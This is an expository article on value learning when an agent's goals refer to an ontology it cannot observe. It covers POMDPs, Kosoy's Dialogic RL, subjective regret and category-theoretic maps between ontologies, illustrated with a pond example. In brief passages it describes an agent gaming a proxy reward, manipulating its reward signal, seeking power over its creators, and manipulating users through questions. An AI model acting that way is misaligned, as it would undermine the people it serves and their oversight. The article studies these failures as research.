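# Ontological uncertainty in value learning: agents whose goals are defined over an ontology they cannot observe

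## Goals about things an agent cannot observe

An AI system meant to serve a person has to learn what the person wants, and those wants refer to the world as the person pictures it. The system may picture the world differently, and it cannot observe the person's picture directly to check. The person may also care about things that neither of them can observe.

People often care about things they cannot observe. Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually doesn't see the result when it happens, and may never see it. She still knows that her goal is for a person to live, not to receive a thank-you letter, even if she would enjoy one.

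An *agent* is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Its *ontology* is the model it uses to describe the world, which specifies what states or things exist, how they change, and what they cause the agent to observe. (Philosophers also use the word more broadly, for the study of what exists.) A *reward function* scores single states or steps, while a *utility function* scores whole outcomes or histories. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its *belief* is those probabilities updated on what it has done and seen.

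### A pond with a hidden condition

The standard way to write down a small ontology of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The definition below follows Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, with small changes of notation. A finite POMDP consists of

- a finite set S of states, one of which holds at any moment;
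- a finite set A of actions;
- a finite set O of observations;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward function R, which gives each state in S a number between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Kosoy merges T and Z into a single table of joint probabilities. Unlike the classical definition, Kosoy's allows R to be imperceptible, meaning that the agent may never receive the number R assigns.

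Take a pond. It is either healthy or sick, and its caretaker cannot tell which by looking, because only the surface is visible. The surface is either clear or green. Each day the caretaker can leave the pond alone, aerate it by pumping in air, or skim the scum off the top. A healthy pond has reward 1 and a sick one has reward 0. These invented probabilities complete the model:

| Action | Healthy pond stays healthy | Sick pond recovers | Surface clear if now healthy | Surface clear if now sick |
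|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Aerate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Skim | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The caretaker's belief b gives a probability to each state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = [ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state before the observation. Z weights this probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

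Suppose the caretaker starts with a belief of 0.5 that the pond is healthy and leaves it alone for a day. The predicted chance of health is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, since a sick pond never recovers unaided. The caretaker then looks and sees a clear surface. The chance that the pond is healthy and the surface clear was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that the pond is sick and the surface clear was 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the new belief in health is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. A green surface would have lowered it to 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1. Skimming makes the surface clear whether or not the pond is healthy, so the caretaker learns nothing from looking and the belief stays at the predicted 0.4.

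From the same starting belief, the pond has a 0.4 chance of being healthy tomorrow if the caretaker leaves it alone or skims it, and a 0.75 chance if the caretaker aerates it. So the caretaker should aerate, though they may never find out for certain whether it worked. An agent can therefore pursue a goal sensibly without being able to observe whether it has been met, provided its model is right, but this is a large assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues pose the planning problem for an agent that already has a complete and correct model of how the world works and what is rewarded.

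### Unknown states, unknown rewards, unknown ontologies

The caretaker above is unsure only about which state holds, and belief updates are designed to handle that kind of uncertainty. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' running example might be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. It has a map of the building and is unsure only about its position on the map.

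An agent can also know all the possible states and be unsure how to score them. *Reward function learning the value function* describes a domestic robot that has an accurate picture of the kitchen and has been switched on, but has not yet been told whether its job is cooking or washing. In the pond's case, the caretaker might think it 80% likely that the owner wants a healthy pond (a reward of 1 for healthy and 0 for sick) and 20% likely that the owner doesn't care (0.5 for both). The average reward is then 0.9 for healthy and 0.1 for sick, and the caretaker can plan with these values as before. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, which LessWrong's *Value learning* summarises, likewise assigns a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call this kind of uncertainty axiological and observe that decision theorists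 have given it far less attention than uncertainty about facts.

Now suppose a biologist tests the water and reports that "healthy" and "sick" are the wrong categories. Two things matter, whether the water holds enough oxygen and whether the algae are producing toxin. These vary independently, so there are four possible states instead of two. Enough oxygen and no toxin sounds like "healthy", and too little oxygen with toxin sounds like "sick", but R doesn't specify a reward for a well-oxygenated pond full of toxin. Watching the surface for longer won't supply one, because the missing reward isn't a fact about the pond. The agent faces ontological uncertainty, meaning that it doesn't know which states exist and so doesn't know what its goal is about.

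De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so it has learned more about the world but can no longer evaluate anything in it. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, and the term is still used. Research on teachable machines includes less dramatic versions. Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding*, consider a learner that takes instruction from a teacher while unaware of concepts that the task depends on.

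A caretaker who knows the two states but not the probabilities in the table is a borderline case. Strictly speaking, a different T is a different ontology, since an ontology includes how things change. But the list of states stays the same, so every reward is still defined, and ordinary learning methods can estimate the probabilities. Kosoy begins with learning problems of this kind, in which S, A and O are fixed while T and R are unknown.

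Uncertainty about rewards can also be hard to separate from uncertainty about states. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first they see only two possibilities, sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Plausibly, they have learned something about their values and also split "sharing" into outcomes they had not told apart. Their case is mild because the new outcomes are subdivisions of an old one, which is not true for the physicist's agent.

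A designer could also try to treat ontological uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty about states. De Blanc suggests writing a single large model and assigning utilities to only some of its states. For the pond, the model would contain the two old states and the four new ones, and the question of which ontology is right would become the question of which of the six states holds. This works just as well for prediction, but four of the six states have no reward, so the agent must still extend its goal to cover them. Ontological uncertainty therefore differs from ordinary uncertainty mainly in its effect on goals, and an agent that only made predictions could ignore the difference.

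### Why not score the observations?

An agent can avoid this problem if its goal refers only to the inputs it can receive. Its model of the world may change radically, but the set of possible inputs stays the same, so no change of ontology affects the goal.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an idealised description of general intelligence, is a theoretical agent that takes an action and receives a percept at each step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the percept is an observation together with a reward, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI's prior includes every computable environment and reward function and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight.

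Those hypotheses include worlds where the pond has two states, worlds where it has four, and worlds with no pond. AIXI is therefore about as uncertain of the world's hidden contents as an agent could be. This uncertainty doesn't undermine its goal, because every hypothesis predicts a stream of rewards, and AIXI can compare plans by adding up the rewards.

Suppose the pond caretaker's reward is 1 whenever the surface is clear. From the starting belief of 0.5, leaving the pond alone gives a 0.60 chance of reward, aerating gives about 0.78, and skimming guarantees it. The caretaker therefore skims every day, while the pond falls sick and never recovers. Alice would make the same mistake if she donated to maximise the thank-you letters she receives.

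De Blanc grants that humans and other animals rely partly on signals like this, but finds the approach unsatisfactory for machines. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The system that produces the signal is also part of the world, so the agent may try to manipulate it. Wyeth and Hutter are also concerned about reward signals, since AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, defined over the whole history of actions and percepts, but these functions still don't include the agent's hidden surroundings.

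In one sense, a score over histories can stand in for a goal about the world. In Kosoy's construction, each history gets the reward that the agent expects from the hidden state, given that history. For the pond left alone, a clear surface would score 0.6 and a green one 0.1. A clear surface after skimming would score only 0.4, so the caretaker gains nothing by skimming. However the agent acts, its expected total score is the same as its expected total under the original hidden reward.

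However, computing those scores requires a model that includes "healthy" and a prior over the model's states. If the biologist later replaces the model, the scores become outdated too. Scores over observations therefore avoid ontological problems only when they ignore the hidden world. Kosoy adds a technical drawback, which is that the conversion does not preserve *regret*, a standard measure of how well an agent learns. Regret is the value an agent loses compared with a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start.

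### Learning someone else's goals

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from behaviour, answers or feedback, in order to act on it. It is attractive because people are bad at writing their goals down. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it to, and that the program could match their intentions poorly. A value learner can avoid the errors of a hand-written goal, but it faces ontological uncertainty almost at once, because the goal it is trying to learn is defined in another mind's ontology.

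Suppose the pond's owner thinks in terms of "healthy" and "sick", and stops aerating whenever the surface looks clear. An AI with the biologist's four-state model notices that toxin is often present on those days. If it assumes that the owner shares its model, it will conclude that the owner doesn't mind toxin. More likely, the owner has never thought about toxin. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, finds that the usual methods do not distinguish the human's ontology from the AI's, and so make the same assumption. These methods include inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The post proposes instead that the AI hold a joint prior over the human's ontology and the utility function defined on it, and learn both together.

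Even an AI that guessed its owner's ontology perfectly would still have to act in the world as the AI understands it. *The AI is the model* gives the example of a man who wants to go to the gym. The AI has to find a level of description at which he wants anything, because he doesn't want a specific state of the model that the AI uses to predict the world.

Researchers have tried several ways to close this gap. Kosoy proposes that the AI assign probabilities to the possible ontologies. De Blanc translates the utility function from the old model into the new one. A more conservative approach keeps one ontology permanently and only divides its states more finely. One could also define values so that they apply in every ontology from the outset, which would leave nothing to translate, or search for variables that different models of the same world share. Work on human feedback starts instead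 with a model of the features and beliefs behind a person's judgements. Researchers disagree most sharply about how much of a hidden ontology anyone could learn from what a person does and says, and about what an agent should do when it discovers that the thing its user valued does not exist.

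## Being uncertain which ontology a user's values are stated in

Under Kosoy's proposal, the ontology behind a person's preferences is probably hidden from both the person and the AI. The pond's owner can say that a green surface is worrying without knowing whether what they call "healthy" is one condition or several that usually occur together. The user is therefore probably uncertain about their own mind as well as the pond, and nobody can simply tell the AI which ontology is right.

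Kosoy suggests writing each candidate ontology as a POMDP or as a suitable Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. She also argues that the candidates form a category rather than just a set, but an agent choosing between two or three of them does not need the extra structure.

She made the suggestion in an online comment from around 2020, after she had first described the scheme it was meant for, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning (Dialogic RL). She was scheduled to present the scheme on 17 August 2020 at the *AI Safety Discussion Days*, a series of online meetings. In her abstract, she calls it a draft proposal for solving the alignment problem from end to end. She dislikes the term "ontological crisis" because she thinks it presupposes a framing that may not be useful. In a reply printed in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*,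 a post that explains her work to non-specialists, she says that what matters is understanding how an agent's utility function can depend on quantities it cannot observe.

### Learning by asking questions

Dialogic RL is meant to transfer what the user knows, including what they value, to an AI through conversation. The AI has a formal model of the world that covers its observations and actions, the user's rewards, and anything that could manipulate the user or corrupt their answers. It uses a precise formal language to ask questions about this model, such as how probable a statement is or what the expected value of a quantity is.

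Most people couldn't read such a question, so the AI attaches an annotation in ordinary language. It has to explain the question this way and convince the user that the translation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and then answers the question if they can. For the pond, the formal question might be about the expected reward when oxygen is high and toxin is present, and the annotation might be "How good would it be if the fish could breathe but the algae were poisonous?" Once the user and the AI agree on what "poisonous" means, the AI can use the word to define more complicated terms, and over time they build a shared language.

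Questions can also do harm, because an AI that searched hard enough for an effective question might find one that manipulates the user. Kosoy's remedy is quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. This works only if useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones, which the scheme assumes. To guard against misleading annotations, the AI could also write an argument against each of its translations. In its physical actions, the AI starts from a fairly safe baseline, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and departs from it as it learns.

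### Regret relative to what the user knows

A regret bound is a proof that an agent's regret stays below some limit. When the reference agent knows the true environment, hidden rewards can make low regret impossible. Kosoy gives an example with two hypotheses that call for different actions and that no experiment can tell apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hypotheses are equally likely and that each has its own correct action, which earns 1 a day if that hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. Whichever action the agent takes, its expected reward is 0.5 a day. The reference agent knows which hypothesis is true and earns 1 a day, so the agent falls behind by an average of 0.5 a day forever.

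In Dialogic RL the reference agent knows only what the user knows. Write μ for the user's beliefs about how the world works and what is valuable in it, and θ for one possibility that these beliefs allow. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π, θ) is its long-run average reward if θ is true. Then

subjective regret of π = max over π′ of E[V(π′, θ)] − E[V(π, θ)]

where E averages over the possibilities θ, weighted by μ. If the user knows which of the two actions is good, the reference agent earns 1 a day, and the AI can catch up by asking. If the user doesn't know, the reference agent earns 0.5 as well and the AI has no regret. Kosoy requires subjective regret to vanish as the AI plans over longer and longer horizons, on which the time it spends asking questions hardly matters.

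An AI with no subjective regret can still do badly for a misinformed user, since the reference agent starts from the user's mistaken beliefs. The AI and the reference agent can both learn from what they observe, but they can't come to believe something the user had ruled out. Kosoy addresses a different limit, that users can't work out all the consequences of what they know. If the AI knew no more than they do, it might be unable to build more detailed models of the world than a human could. She would therefore let the user's knowledge refer to calculations that the AI could carry out but the user never could.

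*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AI safety* questions whether a regret bound can do as much for safety as Kosoy hopes. The post predicts that a powerful AI will build its world model through active planning, so researchers would have to rule out dangerous behaviour in that process before they could prove any bound. A related worry is that real systems may not reason in a Bayesian way. Kosoy replies that she makes no strong claims about what the algorithms do, and that a bound is a useful thing to require of them.

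### Two ontologies in one conversation

The AI asks about its own model of the world, but the user's values refer to the user's model, so the AI needs a set of hypotheses about the user's ontology, each of which predicts different answers. An owner who thinks only of "healthy" and "sick" might reject the annotation about poisonous algae as meaningless, or answer as if the question were about any healthy pond. An owner who already worries about toxin would answer differently. Each reply changes the probabilities the AI assigns to its hypotheses, although replies can reveal only so much.

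The AI's own actions cause a further mismatch. The AI needs to know what the user thinks would happen under each action the AI could take, but the user doesn't see these choices from the AI's position. Kosoy treats the AI's whole policy as an action the user takes by programming the AI, and everything the AI then does and observes as part of the outcome. The user's beliefs are then represented by a function σ that assigns each policy π a probability distribution σ(π) over histories of actions and observations.

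An AI that chooses its actions one at a time can't plug σ straight into its planning, since σ gives probabilities only for whole policies. Kosoy converts σ into a model with Knightian uncertainty, which means uncertainty expressed by a set of probability distributions and not by a single one. The AI judges each policy by its worst case over that set. For an AI that never randomises, the model works like this:

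1. An imaginary adversary called Murphy guesses the AI's policy.
2. The world behaves as σ predicts for the guessed policy.
3. If the AI ever departs from the guess, it enters "Nirvana", a state with maximal reward forever.

Murphy wants the AI to do badly, but if Murphy guesses wrongly what the AI will do, the AI gets the best possible result as soon as its actions expose the error. Suppose, as an invented example, that the owner believes a water company reads the AI's program in advance and sends clean water only if the AI won't also draw on the village reserve. The AI can't tell which water is in the pipe. Clean water is worth 0.8 and dirty water 0.2, and drawing on the reserve adds 0.1 in either case. An AI that treated the water in the pipe as fixed would draw on the reserve for the extra 0.1. In Kosoy's model, an AI that draws on the reserve gets 0.3 if Murphy guesses correctly and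 1 if not, so its worst case is 0.3. An AI that holds back has a worst case of 0.8, so the model favors holding back, which is the right choice given what the owner believes.

The AI thus adopts the user's view of what its choices can influence. Kosoy allows for two ways to do the translation. Someone could explain these semantics to the user, or the formal language could refer to the user's own picture of the alternatives and leave the conversion to the AI. One commenter found Nirvana distasteful and likened it to a proof by contradiction. Kosoy replied that she wasn't sure she liked it either and would be interested in a solution without it.

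### Users who change their minds

Subjective regret assumes that the user has one coherent set of beliefs. Real users give different answers on different days, sometimes without having learned anything. Kosoy models this as a game with a separate player for every possible history of actions and observations. Each player has the beliefs and reward function that the user would have after that history, and chooses the AI's next action. In equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Regret is the value lost relative to equilibrium, summed over the players whose histories actually occur. For a user who updates by Bayes' rule on what the AI observes, this regret equals the subjective regret defined above.

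Because the user can be unsure even of their current reward function, Kosoy can distinguish a user coming to better understand what they already wanted, which is legitimate, from a change in the reward function itself, which is illegitimate. Under the equilibrium policy, the AI encourages the first kind of change and tries to prevent the second. The AI also uses the user's opinion of their own future judgement to decide whether to wait before an irreversible step.

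A change of ontology is hard to classify in this way. After the biologist's report, the owner distinguishes four states of the pond instead of two and has to decide how bad toxin is. If the owner already gave some probability to an ontology that included toxin, this looks like learning. If the idea had never occurred to them, they had no earlier opinion to improve on, and it is unclear whether they discovered a value or acquired one. Uncertainty over ontologies helps here only when the new ontology was already among the candidates.

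Kosoy also points out that the regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately. Such an AI might be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without having learned that it shouldn't. She therefore adds a second requirement, that the AI's learning algorithm have low "dangerousness" with respect to every event the AI could observe. Dangerousness is measured by comparing two agents. Until the event happens, one follows the safe baseline and the other follows the learning algorithm. Afterwards, both do whatever the user would judge best. The algorithm's dangerousness is the first agent's expected utility minus the second's. The switch at the event is meant to catch an AI that does no immediate damage but destroys opportunities that a better AI could have used later.

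She argues that this may be achievable, because an AI can check how well it predicts the user's answers without assuming anything about the user's beliefs, and can fall back on the baseline when its predictions are poor. But she concedes that the requirement looks infeasible if the scheme also depends on debate, because in the worst case the AI can't be certain that no further rebuttal would change the user's answer.

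### Choosing between plans

Once the AI has a probability for each candidate ontology, the natural rule is to average over the ontologies and, within each, over its states:

V(a) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ) × Σₛ P(s | Oᵢ, a) Uᵢ(s)

P(Oᵢ) is the probability that the user's values refer to ontology Oᵢ. The inner sum runs over the states of that ontology, P(s | Oᵢ, a) is the chance that plan a leads to state s, and Uᵢ(s) is what state s is worth to the user.

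In an invented example, an AI thinks it 70% likely that a pond's owner cares only whether the pond is healthy or sick (O₁), and counts any pond with enough oxygen as healthy. It thinks it 30% likely that the owner's values refer to oxygen and toxin separately (O₂). Plan A is a chemical treatment that always restores the oxygen but has a 0.8 chance of leaving toxin behind. Its value is 1 under O₁. Under O₂, the owner values a toxic pond at 0 and a clean one at 1, so the plan's expected value is 0.2. Plan B replaces the water slowly. It has a 0.7 chance of producing a pond that is good under both ontologies, and otherwise achieves nothing. The AI can also ask the owner whether they would worry about a pond that looked and smelled fine.

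| | O₁ | O₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Value of plan A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Value of plan B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Chance the owner answers yes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

Without asking, the AI should choose plan A, by 0.76 to 0.70. Now suppose it asks. If the owner says yes, the probability of O₁ falls to 0.14 / 0.41, or about 0.34. Plan A is then worth only about 0.47, so the AI switches to plan B and gets 0.70. If the owner says no, the probability of O₁ rises to 0.56 / 0.59, or about 0.95, and plan A is worth about 0.96. The expected value of asking first is therefore

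0.41 × 0.70 + 0.59 × 0.959 ≈ 0.853

This is 0.093 more than the AI gets without asking, so the question is worthwhile if asking it reduces expected value by less than that. An AI that knew the ontology for certain would expect 0.91, so this one imperfect question captures about 60% of the possible gain. An AI that assumed the most probable ontology was correct would choose plan A and see no reason to ask.

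### Utilities without a common scale

These sums assume that a unit of value under O₁ is worth the same as a unit under O₂. But the zero and unit of a utility function that represents someone's choices are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If every value in the O₂ column were doubled, an owner with that ontology would make the same choices, but plan A would then average 0.82 and plan B 0.91, so the AI would choose plan B. The two plans tie when the O₂ values are 1.4 times as large as in the table. Moving the zero doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it adds the same amount to both plans' averages.

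Kosoy doesn't say how to set this factor, and it isn't clear where one would come from. Each POMDP has its own states and reward function, and the definition doesn't link the units of one reward function to those of another. Her rewards lie between 0 and 1 by convention, which is no evidence that the gap between the best and worst ponds matters equally to an owner who thinks about toxin and to one who doesn't. The owner's behaviour is little help either, because an owner who acts on one ontology never has to trade off its rewards against those of another.

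Outcomes that appear in both ontologies could be used to set a common scale. If "healthy" in O₁ means the same as "enough oxygen and no toxin" in O₂, and "sick" means "too little oxygen, with toxin", then giving each pair equal value fixes both the zero and the unit. This method assumes that the owner would value a clean pond equally under either description. It also fails if the ontologies don't share at least two outcomes of different value.

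Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. They call it the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, because each theory measures the value of actions in its own units. Some propose following the most probable theory, which avoids comparisons but ignores a less probable theory even when far more is at stake according to that theory. Others rescale the theories so that the values each gives to the available options have the same variance. With only two options, this method also always favours the more probable theory, so it selects plan A.

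Adding a third plan can reverse the result. Suppose plan C is worth 0 under O₁ and 0.45 under O₂, which makes it worse than plan B under both. Measured in standard deviations, plan A now leads plan B by 0.72 under O₁ and trails it by 2.45 under O₂. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.50 in favour of plan A and 0.73 in favour of plan B. Adding plan C would therefore make the AI switch to plan B, even though it would never choose plan C itself.

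Ontological uncertainty is harder than moral uncertainty in one respect, because moral theories usually evaluate the same outcomes, while ontologies can disagree about which outcomes exist. But the candidate ontologies all concern one person's values, so the AI could ask that person how they would trade a sure gain in oxygen against a risk of toxin if toxin turned out to matter to them. The answer would give a common scale for comparing value across the ontologies, provided the user can judge using an ontology they may not hold.

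### Knowing what you want but not how to write it down

A designer can also be uncertain about a goal even when they know which states exist. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the facts, from specification uncertainty, which comes from not having had the time to write something down. A designer might know how an environment works well enough to program it in Python eventually, but before starting, they still don't know which program would be correct. They can have this uncertainty about the transition rule, the starting state or the reward function.

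Marklund and colleagues treat all uncertainty about the reward function as specification uncertainty. They assume that people could, in principle, write out their preferences given enough time. Kosoy's user might never be able to, because more time doesn't help someone who can't observe the ontology their preferences refer to. The formal models differ accordingly. Marklund and colleagues let the transition rule, the starting state and the reward function vary at random, but they fix the set of states. Their version for partially observable environments also fixes the set of observations. In the pond example, their designer might be unsure how bad toxin is, but the set of states would already include toxin.

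Both approaches judge an AI by a person's uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues treat the prior as the designer's, because a prior built into the agent is part of the design being evaluated and is therefore a poor standard for judging it. Kosoy measures subjective regret using the user's beliefs.

A fixed set of states doesn't remove the problem of scale, because Marklund and colleagues still average over possible reward functions. In their example, an agent moves around a grid that contains one location to seek and one to avoid, both placed at random. The reward is highest at the first and lowest near the second, and the highest and lowest rewards don't depend on where the locations are. The candidate reward functions therefore all use the same units by design. If the sizes of these rewards varied between candidates, the average would depend on them, just as the choice between plans A and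 B depends on the scale of O₂.

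## Why ontologies are better treated as a category than as a set

Kosoy claims that a single ontology has structure that a bare set of states lacks, and that the possible ontologies taken together have structure that a set of ontologies lacks. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

### What ties a state to the world

Suppose an AI has two states in its memory, 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 for state 0. The AI can't act on this goal, because all pairs of states are interchangeable as bare sets, so state 0 could equally be a healthy pond, a sick pond or an open door.

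The pond's probabilities remove the ambiguity. When the caretaker leaves the pond alone, one state shows a clear surface nine times in ten and the other four times in ten. One state also turns into the other unaided, but the reverse never happens. Someone who had these numbers without the names could work out which state people call "healthy". This is the reason to write an ontology as a POMDP. When an ontology has several variables, a Bayesian network can distinguish them in the same way. In a network for the biologist's pond, oxygen and toxin would differ in how they change and how they affect the surface, whatever their names.

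Transition rules matter even when observations can't distinguish states. If skimming were the only possible action, the two states would always look the same, but they would still differ in the model because only the healthy one could turn into the other.

### Maps that preserve structure

A category consists of objects and maps between them, called morphisms. Every object has an identity morphism to itself, and a morphism can be composed with any other that starts where it ends. The objects don't have to form a set, and POMDPs don't form one, because anything can serve as a state. For every set x there is a POMDP whose only state is x, so a set of all POMDPs would yield a set of all sets, which standard set theory doesn't allow.

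A designer can fix that technicality by choosing standard names for states. The more important problem is that the names carry no meaning. A pond model with states "healthy" and "sick" is the same ontology as a copy with states 0 and 1, but the two are different members of any set that contains them.

Take two POMDPs, M and M′, with the same actions and observations. A morphism from M to M′ is a function f from the states of M to the states of M′ that satisfies two conditions for every state s, action a, observation o and target state t:

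Σ T(s′ | s, a) = T′(t | f(s), a), summing over the states s′ with f(s′) = t

Z(o | s, a) = Z′(o | f(s), a)

The first condition requires the states that f merges into t to have the same combined probability in M as t has in M′. The second requires a state and its image to produce the same observations with the same probabilities. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) uses essentially this definition to build a category of POMDPs without rewards, except that its observations depend only on the state. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of map to describe how a simplified model can stand in for a detailed one.

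For the pond, let f send both of the biologist's states with enough oxygen to "healthy" and both states with too little to "sick". If toxin has no effect on the oxygen or the surface, and the other probabilities match, f is a morphism. Suppose instead that a well-oxygenated pond keeps its oxygen overnight with probability 0.8 if it is clean but only 0.6 if it is toxic. The two-state model allows only one probability of staying healthy overnight, so f is no longer a morphism. Zhang and colleagues point out that the requirement is strong and that many useful simplifications don't meet it. One can also require that maps meet it only approximately.

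An isomorphism is a morphism with an inverse. Between POMDPs, it matches the states one to one and leaves every probability unchanged. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a POMDP to itself, so it relabels the states without changing the probabilities. The identity map is always an automorphism. The pond has no others, because swapping its two states would preserve the probabilities only if 0.9 equalled 0.4.

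Morphisms matter for value learning because a morphism f from M to M′ turns a reward function R′ on M′ into one on M. Each state s of M gets the reward R′(f(s)), so a toxic pond with enough oxygen would get the reward for "healthy". Zhang and colleagues prove general results of this kind, including some for value functions and safety conditions. In the other direction, a reward on the detailed model M defines one on the simpler model M′ only if it is the same for all the states that f merges.

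De Blanc carries utilities between ontologies in this way, by composing the utility function with a map. He asks that the map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their labels, and that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. Automorphisms limit this method. If the user's ontology has an automorphism that exchanges two states, then exchanging those states in any map into it gives a second map that fits the structure equally well, but the two maps may assign the reward to different states.

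### Which maps should count

The definition above is one choice among several, and published categories of decision problems differ in what they allow a morphism to change.

*Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022) lets a morphism map actions as well as states. Its objects are MDPs, which are like POMDPs except that the agent sees the state directly. Every MDP in this category has a morphism to the MDP with one state and one action, so the existence of a morphism between two problems doesn't show that they are alike. *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026) pairs a map of states with a map of observations. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies several agents who must cooperate without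 having agreed on names for anything. Its isomorphisms can relabel agents, states, actions and observations at once, as long as the probabilities and rewards stay the same.

This freedom can make a goal indistinguishable from its opposite. One of de Blanc's agents believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, can see when it has reached either end, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. If a relabelling could swap "left" with "right" among the actions and also swap the views from the two ends, nothing in the corridor's structure except the reward would distinguish the right-hand end from the left. De Blanc rules out such a relabelling by holding the agent's possible inputs and outputs fixed.

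Fixing the actions and observations seems right for comparing candidate ontologies for one user, who has the same eyes and hands under every candidate. Comparing the user's ontology with the AI's is harder because the AI has different sensors and can take different actions. A map between the two ontologies would also have to translate actions and observations.

Rewards involve a similar choice. Bakirtzis and colleagues define one category without rewards and another in which morphisms must preserve them exactly. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) gives rewards a separate map. The MDP homomorphisms in *Unifying Causal Inference and Reinforcement Learning using Higher-Order Category Theory* (2022), which go back to Ravindran and Barto, must preserve rewards as well as transitions. The category without rewards is the natural starting point for a designer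 who wants to carry a reward into a new ontology, because the new ontology doesn't yet have a reward for the map to preserve.

Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms and those in *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) also have to reach every state of the target. This excludes the maps that Bakirtzis and colleagues use to describe one MDP as part of a larger one. Value learning may need those maps too. For example, if the biologist's model includes a drained pond and the owner has never thought of draining it, the owner's model might be the part of the biologist's model in which nobody drains the pond.

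Some definitions do not refer to hidden states. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) defines a POMDP morphism as a map between classes of histories that preserves the start, the transitions and the probabilities of later observations. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* compares several definitions under which two models are equivalent if they produce the same observations over time. It discusses the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input, and argues that a brain can do this without copying the structure of its environment.

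Treating two models as the same ontology whenever they produce the same observations is reasonable for prediction but too coarse for values. Suppose a pond can be healthy or sick but always looks clear because it is only ever skimmed. A model with both states then produces the same observations as a model with a single state. There is even a morphism from the first model to the second, which merges "healthy" with "sick". The owner's reward can't be defined on the merged state, because the two original states have different rewards. An AI that treated the two models as one ontology would lose the distinction the owner cares about. Value learning therefore needs isomorphism, or something close to it, as its standard for when two ontologies are the same.

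### Sixteen machines or ten

An AI that is uncertain about the ontology needs a prior. Treating all ontologies alike, an obvious starting point, is ambiguous even for tiny models.

Consider machines with two states, 0 and 1, one action, and two possible outputs, clear and green. Each state has a fixed next state and a fixed output, and no starting state is specified. There are four possible rules for the next state and four ways to assign the outputs, so there are 16 machines. Swapping the names 0 and 1 often turns one machine into another, and two machines related this way are isomorphic. If isomorphic machines are counted as one, there are 10. The table gives the number of labelled versions of each.

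| Next state | Both clear | Both green | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to itself | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each state leads to the other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both lead to the same state | 2 | 2 | 2 that settle on clear, 2 that settle on green |

Four of the ten machines have only one labelled version each, because swapping their states changes nothing. The swap is an automorphism of these four, while the other six have only the identity automorphism.

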